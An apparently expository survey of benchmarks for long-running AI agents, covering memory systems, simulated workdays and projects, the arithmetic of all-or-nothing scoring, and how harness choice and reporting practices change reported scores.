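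The near-zero shopping scores understate how often the agents chose correctly. With plain history, the agent got 58% of the purchases right, but a task counted as complete only if all six purchases were correct.

The pattern is reversed in web search, where the agent with Mem0 got the last search right in 24% of tasks but got only 9% of all searches right. An agent can therefore reach the final answer without getting the earlier searches right, although it may still need to remember their conditions. MemoryArena also has no run in which the agent starts each session with an empty memory, so its scores can be used to compare memory systems but not to measure how much any of them helped.

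### Gain, and why a stronger model can have less of it

Researchers measure this with the gain, the model's score with carried state minus its score without it. The gain is like the sequential gap, but it is measured on tasks where earlier work should help. A positive gain shows that the carried state was useful, but researchers need controls, such as another user's memory or shuffled records, to find out why.

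Suppose two models answer 100 questions about a company's records, once with notes from earlier sessions and once without:

| Model | Without notes | With notes | Gain | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 80 | 88 | 8 points | 8/20 = 40% |
| Weaker | 40 | 60 | 20 points | 20/60 = 33% |

The stronger model gains less because it already knew how to answer most of the questions. It is still the better choice for the company, with 88 correct answers instead of 60. Its gain is also larger as a share of the improvement that was possible for it. The gain, the final score and the share of possible improvement are all useful, and a study that reports only one of them can make either model look better.

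*Continual Learning Bench* reports gain as a share of the remaining room for improvement. In one of its six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table and column names. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score depends on how many it leaves unused. An agent that remembers the layout needs fewer queries. Halfway through, the table names and data formats change, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. The other domains include software engineering, poker and forecasting sales or disease outbreaks. Experts in each field checked that the tasks were realistic and that experience should help.

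The benchmark compares plain history with several alternatives. A notepad requires the model to maintain its own notes, ACE updates a playbook after each problem, and Claude Code and Codex compact the conversation as it grows. The table gives the share of the possible gain that each system achieved, with 95% confidence intervals where available:

| Model | Plain history | Notepad | Other systems |
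|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | Claude Code 23.9% ± 5.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | Mem0 20.2% ± 5.9, Codex 14.6%, ACE 8.6% ± 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 | 9.4% ± 3.0 | – |

Plain history produced the best result and beat the more elaborate ACE at less than a third of the cost. But Mem0 matched plain history with GPT-5.4, and the notepad did slightly better with Gemini 3.1 Pro, though within the margin of error. *SCLATE* (2026), which tests ten models in three harnesses, also finds that models differ widely in how they use the same memory.

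Plain history may have done well partly because each series had only tens of problems. In Froger and colleagues' much longer coding sessions, summaries worked better than keeping nearly everything.

Agents with equal final scores can also have learned different amounts. GPT-5.4 with a notepad and Gemini 3 Flash with plain history both scored 8.0% on the benchmark's measure of overall performance, but their gains were 7.8% and 16.4%. Gemini started from a lower level and made up the difference through experience. A large gain can reflect a low baseline. In the database task, agents without history often scored zero, which accounts for much of the gain there.

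### Adapting, retaining and generalizing

A single gain doesn't show whether an agent learns quickly, remembers for long or can apply a lesson elsewhere. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCL*, argue that most earlier benchmarks test retrieval from long texts, or string tasks together without much thought about how they relate. They control the order of tasks in coding, deep research and language reasoning. According to *Agent Plasticity* (2026), they measure three abilities separately:

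- Plasticity is the ability to adapt to new experience. For example, a coding agent discovers that a project's tests work only after it starts a database, and it starts the database first in the next task.
- Stability is the ability to keep reusing what it learned. The agent still starts the database after twenty tasks on other parts of the project.
- Generalization is the ability to apply experience to different tasks. The agent recognizes a similar setup in another project.

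An agent could overdo the last of these by trying to start a database in a project that has none, so Shu and colleagues also expect agents not to let irrelevant experience interfere.

*Continual Learning Bench* divides its gain similarly, but with narrower definitions. It measures stability by the gain on the first problem after conditions change, and plasticity by the gain while they stay the same. Plain history and Claude Code were the most plastic systems, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable. GPT-5.4 with plain history had almost no stability, so its gain came from adapting to each new set of conditions. The stability figures use only one problem per change, so luck affects them more.

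*EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) tests generalization more directly, using agents that act in simulated surroundings. An agent completes two basic tasks and then attempts a harder one that combines the skills practiced in both. For each of the 100 hard tasks, the researchers compare this attempt with a baseline attempt made without practice.

### Requests that only the user's history can explain

People often give phone assistants requests such as "modify the group meeting time" without saying which meeting or what the new time is. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) test 118 such requests in *MemU-Bench*. They recorded 29 histories of 100 to 800 steps from people using simulated phones, who followed rough outlines of a day's activities, with interruptions and accidental taps. The agent has to turn the raw history into a memory before it sees the request.

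An agent without history can sometimes succeed by opening one app after another until it finds the meeting, so the benchmark weights success by efficiency. A failure earns nothing, and a success earns half a point if the agent takes 20 steps where a person needs 10.

GPT-5.5 scored 15.7% on this measure without history, 57.6% with a running summary, and 66.9% with AppMem, the researchers' own memory system. The reported improvement of 51.2% is the difference in percentage points between the first and last scores; the score itself more than quadrupled. Most of the gain came from having any record of the history, and organizing that record by app added 9.3 points.

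AppMem writes a separate entry for each app, recording details such as prices and times and whether the user finished the activity. If the user returns to an unfinished activity, AppMem updates the old entry. When a request arrives, it chooses the apps most likely to contain the missing information and reads only their entries. If that isn't enough, it tries other apps. The selection method affected the results. GPT-5.5 scored only 50.5% when an ordinary similarity search chose the entries instead, which was worse than with the plain summary.

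AppMem also handled long histories better than the summary did. GPT-5.5's score fell from 63.7% on shorter histories to 48.2% on longer ones with the summary, and from 68.1% to 64.9% with AppMem. For Claude Opus 4.8, however, the summary was slightly better on shorter histories, so this simpler method may be enough for those.

An agent can also ask the user for clues. Qwen3.5-397B completed 13.6% of the tasks with no history, 35.6% with a summary, and 39.0% when it could ask. AppMem raised the rate to 52.5%. Asking requires some effort from the user, but it is a sensible baseline for any memory meant to make asking unnecessary.

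### Why three attempts are not evidence of learning

In *MemGUI-Bench*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 11 phone agents up to three attempts at each of 128 tasks. They reset the phone between attempts, but agents with a long-term memory could keep it. Agent-S2, which stores lessons from successes and failures, solved 27.3% of the tasks on the first attempt and 49.2% within three. The researchers attribute this rise to its memory.

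But retries alone raise the score, because a task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. If an agent that remembers nothing has an independent 27.3% chance on every attempt at every task, it would solve about 1 − 0.727³ = 62% of them within three attempts. In practice, the rise is smaller because some tasks are always too hard and others always easy, and it would be zero if every task were one or the other. An agent like Agent-S2 could therefore improve by between 0 and 34 points without learning.

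Other agents in the same test confirm this:

| Agent | Long-term memory | First attempt | Within three attempts | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-S2 | Yes | 27.3% | 49.2% | 21.9 |
| T3A | No | 22.7% | 42.2% | 19.5 |
| M3A | No | 32.8% | 47.7% | 14.9 |
| Mobile-Agent-E | Yes | 5.5% | 10.2% | 4.7 |

T3A, which has no long-term memory, improved almost as much as Agent-S2. The researchers also state that agents without long-term memory had a failure recovery rate of only 0.8% to 4.4%, on a measure that gives more credit for recovering sooner. But their detailed results list T3A at 20.7% and M3A at 16.3%, not far below Agent-S2's 21.5%.

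A better test is to remove an agent's memory and repeat the attempts, which the researchers did on 40 tasks. With its memory, Agent-S2 solved 11 tasks on the first attempt and 7 of the remaining 29 on a retry. Without it, the agent solved 7 on the first attempt and 3 of the remaining 33 on a retry. The agent did better with memory, but the numbers are small enough that chance could explain the difference in retries. Removing the memory also lowered the first-attempt score, when the agent had no earlier failure on the task to learn from. Lessons from other tasks may have helped on first attempts, or the scores may have varied by chance between runs.

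The benchmark also contains 64 pairs of similar tasks with different details. An evaluator could let an agent practice on one task in a pair and score it on the other, with and without memory. The difference in scores would directly measure the gain from memory, and the agent couldn't succeed just by repeating a lucky sequence of actions.

### When memory makes an agent worse

Agents can also carry mistakes forward from earlier sessions. In *Continual Learning Bench*, agents often kept early mistaken beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong. Memory systems also turned individual observations into false general rules. Saved tools can spread mistakes too. In Froger and colleagues' sessions, an agent kept reusing a script that missed some of the user's contacts.

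Information from earlier sessions can go out of date. *Momento* (Merin, Anugraha et al., 2026) tested five models on 161 tasks in which a simulated user returns to a service agent over several sessions. For example, if a customer has a gold membership in March and it lapses in May, an agent that relies on the March conversation in June may apply a discount that the customer no longer has. The agents often left out the tool calls that would have caught such changes, especially those that look up membership status and benefits.

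The models were also unreliable. The best one, Gemma 4 31B, solved 78.3% of the tasks at least once in three runs but only 47.8% in all three. Merin and colleagues blame the agents' misplaced trust in old sessions, but they didn't run the same tasks without the history, and agents might skip these checks in a single session too. The scoring is also strict, because a run that omits a required check fails even if the final booking or order is correct.

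Zhu and colleagues examined how memory deteriorates over a longer deployment, using simulated conversations that run for 50 sessions in their main experiments. They distinguish four kinds of loss. Compression drops facts when the system writes or rewrites its memory. Interference occurs when similar entries crowd out the right one. Revision errors occur when a fact changes and the agent gives the old version. Maintenance losses follow events such as replacing the model that manages the memory. The table gives results for memory systems running on GPT-6-luna:

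| Memory system | Facts missing at the end | Drop in accuracy on facts still stored (points) | Changed facts answered with an old value | Extra loss of stored facts after a model replacement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the raw history | 0% | 37 | 54% | 0 |
| Running summary | 56% | 21 | 13% | 24 |
| Repeatedly consolidated memory | 97% | 17 | 4% | −1 |
| Mem0 | 8% | 18 | 35% | 1 |
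| Notes the agent manages itself | 9% | 3 | 6% | 18 |
| SimpleMem, which extracts and retrieves facts | 0% | 11 | 9% | 0 |

Keeping the entire raw history prevents facts from disappearing, but the agent increasingly retrieves the wrong ones. Consolidating the memory keeps changed facts current but loses nearly all the others. Users may not notice either problem. When GPT-4o-mini searched the raw history, it rarely admitted that it didn't know and increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else. The test asked only for a value, which may have discouraged the model from expressing doubt.

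These losses aren't inevitable. When an agent using Claude Haiku 5.5 managed its own notes, losses were 4% or less on all four measures. A stronger model helped most when it also wrote the memory. When it only read search results, it couldn't recover facts the search had missed.

Even with the complete history in context, agents struggled to count related events or to state what a value had been before its latest change, because no single record contained the answer.

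### A separate agent that decides when to remind

An agent can also have the right information in its context and fail to use it when it matters. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) addressed this with a separate memory agent that follows the main agent's work. At every step, it reads the last eight messages and updates its notes on requirements, facts and failed attempts. It then either sends the main agent a short reminder or stays silent.

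In one customer-service task, a traveler claimed to have gold status, but the airline's records listed a regular membership. The main agent paid compensation based on the claim when it had no reminders, but relied on the records when it received them.

With Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 37.6% to 45.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and from 55.0% to 61.8% on customer-service tasks. Part of this gain may come from having a stronger model look over Sonnet's work. When Opus 4.6 did the tasks itself, adding a second copy of Opus as the memory agent raised its Terminal-Bench score only from 43.5% to 45.9%, or two more tasks out of 85.

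Wu and colleagues also removed parts of the system to find out what made the reminders useful. The table gives Sonnet's results on the customer-service tasks in that experiment:

| What Sonnet 4.5 received | Success over all 278 tasks | Average of the three service domains |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| Reminders based on notes, only when useful | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Reminders based on notes at every step | 61.5% | 63.5% |
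| Advice from the same model without stored notes | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| All the notes at every step | 58.6% | 61.5% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0 | 60.8% | 62.1% |

Every kind of help improved the score, and a selected reminder worked better than showing Sonnet all the notes. The benefit of staying silent at some steps is less certain, because Sonnet solved about one more task overall when it was reminded at every step. Even with advice that used no stored notes, it came within about one task of its result with the full system. Selective reminders have a clearer lead when scores are averaged across domains, but that lead depends heavily on the 50 airline tasks.

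The memory agent also has to be able to judge what matters. Using an untrained Qwen3.5-27B as the memory agent lowered the main agent's score on another set of command-line tasks from 0.709 to 0.693. With a trained version, the score was 0.734. In all these experiments, the memory agent worked within a single task. To help a user who returns weeks later, it would also have to check whether a note was still true before repeating it.

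## Simulating whole workdays and long projects

Employees usually have several requests to deal with at once. Someone in operations might start a refund, wait for a colleague's approval, and set the refund aside when a large customer cancels an order. To test agents on this kind of work, researchers build a simulated company, give the agent a job in it, and check the company's records afterwards.

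Earlier simulations were much simpler. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent ran a single vending machine. Each subtask was very easy, so a failing business suggested that the agent had trouble staying coherent over time. Performance often got worse over long runs. A later version simulated a full year.

Such tests mainly score how much money the business makes. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending simulation, points out that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails. An agent with a poor balance in December may have set bad prices all year, or it may have done well until October and then stopped ordering stock. Checking each duty separately, such as pricing or ordering, makes the cause clearer.

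### Building a workday that software can check

*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026), which appeared in December, simulates 56 companies. In each one, the agent works a nine-hour day with nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. It has routine duties and coordinates a project across departments that includes subtasks only colleagues can complete. New events arrive during the day, so the agent has to keep changing its priorities.

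Suppose the handbook requires the finance manager's approval for any refund above $500. At 9:20 a customer asks for a $620 refund, but the manager is in a meeting until 11:00. The agent has to request approval, work on something else and remember to return to the refund. At 10:45 a supplier reports a late shipment that threatens the project. An agent that handles the shipment well may still forget the refund.

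Software can grade this invented example from the company's records. It checks that a $620 refund exists, that no payment preceded the approval, and that the payment went out before the deadline. ORGWorld's programs also check business outcomes, prohibited actions and timing. A day counts as solved only if the agent completes every required duty and does nothing forbidden. So an agent can't pass by doing nothing, which breaks no rules, or by approving everything, which might complete all its duties.

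Agents struggle to follow a handbook even when they aren't given a full day's work. *HANDBOOK.md* (Chen, 2026) gives agents company procedures of 20 to 124 pages and checks whether they take required actions and avoid prohibited ones. The best of 30 configurations passed 36.2% of trials. Some agents carried out a required check and then acted against its result, while others followed plausible requests that broke policy.

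Grading also requires the right outcome for each duty. *AutoBuddy* (2026) describes a way to generate these outcomes along with the simulated company. A language model expands a short description of the business, and software then creates positions, access rights and dated events. Code works out the correct result from the records and rules. In one example, three training runs finish at a lab that allows comparisons only between runs trained on the same data. The code computes which comparisons are valid, while the agent is given only the evidence and a colleague's request.

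Simulated colleagues are harder to control than records. If a colleague volunteers a missing fact to one agent and withholds it from another, the two agents have taken different tests. *CoworkerBench* (2026) compares how benchmarks prevent this, for example by restricting what simulated people see, when they act and what they can do. ORGWorld uses hand-written scripts. In one CoworkerBench task, a financial analyst must give the chief financial officer a board presentation by 16:00. At 9:45 someone presses for an answer, and an agent that replies "Most likely yes" fails a check.

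Tests that include colleagues can also check whether an agent follows up. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) places coding agents in an organization with 26 colleagues, each of whom knows part of what the software should do. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right person but obtained only 64% of the requirements the colleagues knew. The agents failed to return to questions that a colleague had put off.

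### From reliable duties to perfect days

Claude Fable 5.2 solved 39 of ORGWorld's 56 days (69.6%), and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 31 (55.4%). Thirteen of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%. With only 56 days, a score near 70% has a standard error of about six percentage points, so luck could account for part of Fable's lead over Gemini.

The wide spread between models is partly a result of the scoring. If an agent has an independent chance p of completing each duty correctly, it completes all n duties with probability pⁿ:

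| Chance of success on each duty | Perfect days with 5 duties | Perfect days with 20 duties | Perfect days with 50 duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |

An agent that gets 98% of its duties right will therefore complete a 20-duty day perfectly only two times in three. On such days, Fable would need to get 98.2% of duties right to earn its score, while a model that solved 20% of days would need 92.3%. A six-point gap in reliability per duty can thus produce a 50-point gap in perfect days. The long checklists in *ARE-bench* have the same effect.

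Failures on real duties are unlikely to be independent. Misreading one rule in the handbook, for example, could easily spoil several duties on the same day. Over 100 days of 20 duties each, a 98% success rate leaves 40 failures. That means 60 perfect days if each failure falls on a different day, but 90 if they come four to a day. An agent's average success rate therefore can't predict its number of perfect days very precisely.

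*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) has agents build 17 web products through 241 successive feature requests. Another agent then tests the finished products with 544 test plans, an average of 32 per product. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of attempts. If failures were independent, a model that passed 98% of plans would pass all 32 plans for a product about 52% of the time. If the 98% and 65% figures come from the same model, its failures were somewhat concentrated in certain products.

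Multiplying an average success rate is an even less reliable way to predict how an agent will do when it repeats the same duty every day. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Guy, 2026) tests agents on 507 business workflows. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts and completed 47.5% of the workflows in all 20 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 66.5% chance of success on every workflow, Opus would have completed only about 0.03% of them every time, so it must have been very reliable on many workflows and poor on others. Kimi-K3 was nine points behind on single attempts but completed only 17.6% of the workflows every time, so a company would notice a much larger difference between the two models than the gap between their averages.

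### When all-or-nothing scoring hides progress

All-or-nothing scoring is informative when one mistake can ruin the result and nobody will check the agent's work. It also magnifies small differences in reliability between strong agents.

For weaker agents, the strict score can miss large improvements. The two leading models in SWE-CoWork passed about 63% of the tests for new functionality but completed fewer than 8% of assignments. When Xuan gave GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving the full requirements at the start, their pass rate on these tests rose by about 16 percentage points, but the share of assignments they completed didn't change. The strict score therefore didn't show that missing information had lowered their performance.

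Strict scoring can also make many tasks too hard for any model to solve, which leaves fewer tasks for comparing models. *Multi-step SWE* (Lin, 2026) has 69 programming tasks, each with 5 to 15 steps that build on the agent's own earlier code. The best of nine models solved 18.5% of the tasks. Every model failed the same 38 tasks, so the comparison between models depends on the other 31.

Once agents become reliable enough, strict scores can rise quickly. Over three releases of one model family, the share of fully working products on ViBench's public tasks rose from 3% to 53%. With 32 test plans per product and independent failures, this would correspond to a rise from about 90% to 98% in the pass rate on each plan. The products were usable far more often, which matters to customers, but the models improved more gradually than the strict score suggests.

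Errors in the checks compound too. If 2% of the checks wrongly reject correct work, a perfect agent would fail about a third of its 20-duty days. ORGWorld's scores therefore depend on its expert reviews and its tests of whether each day is solvable.

Reporting partial and complete success together avoids much of this problem. The OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard reports both for agents tested on 108 computer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*. For workdays, it would also help to report forbidden actions separately, because otherwise sending a newsletter late and paying the wrong supplier both count as one failed day.

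### Projects that no agent finished

*HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) tests everyday projects instead of company workdays. Its 32 projects come from people with varied backgrounds and take place in a simulated world with 70 web applications. A project can take thousands of steps, and later stages depend on the agent's earlier decisions, calculations and files. Graders apply an average of 195 criteria per project.

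The strongest model fully completed 31.5% of subtasks in a minimal harness and 38.5% in a fuller one. No combination of model and harness finished any of the 32 projects. This is unsurprising, because an agent with an independent 38.5% chance of completing each subtask would finish fewer than 1% of projects even if each had only five subtasks. An agent with a true project completion rate of 9% would still have a 5% chance of finishing none of the 32.

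Chua also tested some of the subtasks separately, with the same scoring criteria. Agents did substantially worse on them within complete projects. The comparison is meant to isolate the effect of length, but an agent in the middle of a project also has to work from its own earlier mistakes. To run a late subtask separately, an evaluator has to supply the earlier results it depends on, and would normally supply correct ones. An agent that completes fewer than 40% of its subtasks will often have to continue from wrong results, so it could do worse within projects even if a long history did not affect its abilities.

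Suppose an agent helping a family move miscalculates their maximum rent as $2,400 instead of $2,100, and later chooses an apartment for $2,300. The choice fits the agent's own figure but fails a check against the real budget. The criteria are the same in both conditions, but the earlier mistake counts against the agent only inside the project.

Four conditions would separate the two effects. The success rates here are invented:

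| | Correct earlier results | The agent's own earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| New session | 70% | 50% |
| Full project history | 62% | 40% |

In this example, HandsOffBench's comparison corresponds to the difference between 70% and 40%. A long history lowers the score by 8 points when the earlier results are correct, and inherited errors lower it by 20 points in a new session. To measure the missing conditions, researchers could give the agent's files to a new session, or replace them with correct files in the ongoing one. In the second case, they would need to tell the agent about the change, since its memory of the project would no longer match the files.

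When Froger and colleagues measured the sequential gap on programming tasks, they restored the code before each task, which prevented errors from carrying over. Doing this during a long project would remove the dependence on earlier work that the project is meant to test.

### When the client changes the facts

An agent's files can also become wrong because the facts change, even if the agent made no mistake at first. *DeliverBench* tests this with projects that 13 professionals helped reconstruct from real work lasting weeks or months. The projects include financial due diligence, legal drafting and drug safety reporting. Each has 2 to 15 later releases of materials and client feedback, and simulated clients respond to what the agent submitted.

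In a financing project, for example, a client may correct a payment amount. The agent has to update the schedule that later calculations use, not just mention the correction in a change note. It then has to find every conclusion and document that depended on the old amount.

The benchmark gives two scores. The process score averages the scores of the subtask submissions, each judged on the information available at the time. The final score covers the finished package, including whether its files are consistent and whether the client could use them. Claude Opus 5 had the highest final score, 65.0 out of 100, and passed half of the 150 subtasks at a threshold of 90 points. All seven systems' final scores were 11.3 to 18.5 points lower than their process scores. In the saved files, a closing memo and a task list gave different accounts of what was holding up the project, and a register still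 listed a superseded design decision as active.

These examples suggest that agents had trouble keeping earlier work up to date. However, the final score depends partly on consistency across files, which not all the subtask scores measure, so harder criteria may explain part of the gap. Researchers could test this by grading the final version of each file against its original subtask criteria, adjusted for the new facts.

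Averaged scores suit this benchmark because grading professional documents requires judgment. In a sample from three projects, experts agreed with the benchmark's evaluator on 446 of 478 decisions, or 93.3%. If every disagreement were a wrongly failed item and such errors were independent, a flawless package would pass all of 20 criteria only 25% of the time, but its average score would still be about 93%.

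### Comparing simulations with live work

Companies also have evidence from agents doing their actual work. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

Three such tasks would fill a nine-hour day. If an agent had a 46% chance of completing each one and failures were independent, it would complete all three on about 10% of days. That rate is far below Fable 5.2's 69.6% on ORGWorld, but the work is very different. A simulated day of company procedures may contain many duties that are each much easier than a research task.

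The live figure also depends on what people choose to delegate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of tasks that involved writing complex inference code, the software that runs trained models. An even mix of the two would give an average success rate of 52%, while four checks for every coding task would give 68%. If researchers delegate harder work as agents improve, the average could stay flat.

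People also step in during live work. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of OpenAI's successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An unsupervised simulation would probably count many of these tasks as failures, even if a researcher could have fixed the problem in two minutes. That stricter measure suits a company deciding whether to leave an agent alone all day, but the number and length of interventions are more useful to a company that expects staff to supervise it.

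Simulations give researchers control they don't have over live work. Every agent can face the same late shipment at 10:45, and researchers can repeat the day without the delay to see whether it caused the agent to forget a refund. An agent can pay the wrong supplier without costing anyone money. The evaluator also has a complete list of the agent's duties, and so can catch a missed duty that might go unnoticed for weeks in a real company.

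Much of this control makes the simulation less realistic. The duties are limited to those the designers thought of, and scripted colleagues may be more consistent than real ones. *CoworkerBench* notes that controls on simulated people don't measure how realistic those people are. Each ORGWorld day also takes place in a separate company, so the agent can't benefit from having worked there the day before, whereas a human employee would learn most of the handbook within a few months.

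In a pilot with 700 programming tasks, Slinko and colleagues found that having agents solve each task in several steps roughly doubled the cost without consistently changing the success rate. A simulation that presents work differently than real users do could therefore misestimate the cost even if its success rate is accurate.

High scores in a simulation don't guarantee good work elsewhere. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None of the models, including Fable 5.2, met the group's standard for an employee. The tasks and standards differ from ORGWorld's, so the two results don't contradict each other. A more direct test would simulate a workday at one company, then give the same models similar duties at that company under supervision. If the models that solved more simulated days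 also needed fewer corrections from staff, the simulation would be a useful guide for choosing between models.

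## Making results comparable across studies

Two studies can test the same model on the same tasks and still get different session scores. In Froger and colleagues' coding sessions, a larger context window alone turned a negligible loss for Opus 4.6 into a clear one. If two teams had published these results naming only the model and benchmark, their findings would seem contradictory.

### What to fix or report

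To compare two session scores, researchers need to hold ten things fixed or at least report them:

| Item | What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version and reasoning setting | Providers update models, and a higher reasoning setting can change both success and cost |
| Harness | Name, version, tools, instructions and any modifications | The harness determines what the model sees and what it can do |
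| Context window | The limit used in the test, in tokens | It determines how much history fits |
| Compaction rule | What triggers it, what it removes and how often it ran | Two harnesses with the same window can keep different facts |
| Memory at the start | A saved copy, or a statement that it was empty | Earlier notes can help or mislead the agent |
| Task order | The full order and how the researchers chose it | Each task changes the history for the next |
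| What persists | Conversation, files, memory and environment, listed separately | Each can carry different information and different errors |
| Step and token budget | Limits per task and per session, including time | A shared limit can run out before the last tasks |
| Number of runs | Runs per task in each condition | A single run may be unusually good or bad |
| Infrastructure failures | How many, and whether the researchers repeated, dropped or failed those attempts | Each choice gives a different score |

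*Position* (2026), a position paper on coding benchmarks, recommends that leaderboards require entries to report the model, the harness version, the dataset version and a hash of the environment. Those details are enough to identify an isolated test, but identifying a session also requires a description of its history.

The appendix of *Delivered, Not Used* (2026), a study of coding agents with memory, is a good example of how to report an evaluation setup. It specifies the harness version (mini-SWE-agent 2.4.6), the model's reasoning setting, the rule for ordering the 500 tasks, and the number of runs per configuration, which was four. Each task had limits of 250 steps and 1,200 seconds.

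Publishing a log of past events isn't always enough to reproduce the starting memory. *ReplayLens* (2026) tested a memory that drops its oldest entries when it is full. Loading the same events in a different order changed which ones the memory kept, and the agent did worse. Researchers should therefore save the memory itself.

The length of a history doesn't fully describe it. In *AgentLongBench* (2026), models did worse when the answer was in dense tool logs, even at the same total context length. A session full of database output may therefore be harder than an equally long one full of conversation.

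Token use can differ widely even when scores are close. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites two harnesses in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% and 57.8%. The lower-scoring harness used about 65 times as many input tokens.

Studies also differ in how they handle infrastructure failures. Froger and colleagues repeated attempts that failed because of a crashed virtual machine or a model outage, so that the failure couldn't affect later tasks. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) excludes such attempts from the total but counts attempts that ran out of time or steps. In *Delivered, Not Used*, three attempts whose final tests timed out count as unsolved. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks and crashes interrupt 5 others. Its score is 60% if the crashes count as failures and 60/95 = 63% if they are excluded. That difference is larger than many reported effects of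 history. In a session, repeating the attempt is usually best, but it requires a saved copy of the session from just before the task.

### How much the harness changes a score

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AgencyBench*, tested six models in three harnesses on ten scenarios. Each scenario in the benchmark contains up to five tasks of increasing difficulty, and earlier results affect later ones. In one, the agent builds a board game and keeps adding features. The table gives the average percentage of grading criteria met:

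| Model | Researchers' harness | Anthropic's harness | OpenAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 45.8 | 54.4 | 43.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |

GPT-5.2 beat Claude by 6.6 points in the researchers' harness and lost to it by 17.8 points in Anthropic's. Li and colleagues conclude that models do best in their makers' harnesses, but the evidence comes almost entirely from Claude. GPT-5.2 gained only 1.3 points in OpenAI's harness, which is negligible given that the test had ten scenarios and no margins of error. Google's harness wasn't tested. Still, Claude's gain of 20.5 points in Anthropic's harness is hard to explain by that harness being better for models in general, because the other five models gained an average of only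 1.8 points in it.

Public leaderboards show similar differences. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined models that had entered the SWE-bench leaderboard with at least two harnesses. Their scores typically varied by 15.6 points between harnesses, compared with 5.4 points when someone resubmitted the same model in the same harness. However, the teams also put different amounts of effort into tuning. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among similarly capable models. On SWE-Bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in one standard harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in that harness.

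In a controlled experiment, Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) and repeated many of the runs without changing anything. On 45 hard programming tasks, changing the harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, about the same as repeating a run. Changing the model changed 26%. No harness was best overall, but some did notably better or worse with particular models. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on a larger set of tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks.

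Many of the larger differences in earlier studies come from single runs, so some of them may be noise. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the harness moved a model's score by up to 27 points on 15 customer-service tasks, and repeating an identical setup moved it by 13 points. A poor connection between a harness and a benchmark can also make the harness look weak. Liu and Han cite a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one.

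Their own experiment used separate tasks, so the harnesses had much less history to manage than they would in a long session. Even so, mini-SWE-agent, which has no compaction, overflowed the context window in 11 of 45 attempts in one run with Qwen3.8-27B. The other two harnesses lost at most one attempt that way. Froger and colleagues had to add compaction to mini-SWE-agent before using it for sessions, so the name "mini-SWE-agent" alone doesn't identify the software they tested.

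Measuring the sequential gap removes some of the harness's influence, because a harness that adds five points to both the session score and the separate score leaves the gap unchanged. But compaction acts mainly in the long session. In Froger and colleagues' phone tests, OpenClaw shortened an average of 47.7 old tool outputs per Search task when Opus did the tasks in a session, and 3.6 when it did them separately. A different compaction rule could therefore change the gap while barely affecting the separate scores.

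### Ranking models or ranking complete systems

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how well leaderboard rankings would hold up under new conditions. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of complete systems (a particular model in a particular harness), but between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of models in general.

More tasks can't fully solve this problem. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the reliability of a model ranking approaches:

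reliability = M / (M + H/k)

Here M is the variance between models, H is the variance from how well particular models suit particular harnesses, and k is the number of harnesses. If M and H are equal, the reliability of a test with one harness can't exceed 0.5, however many tasks it has. With three harnesses, the limit is 0.75. In the nine main benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues analyzed, which used two or three harnesses each, adding unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by less than 0.1.

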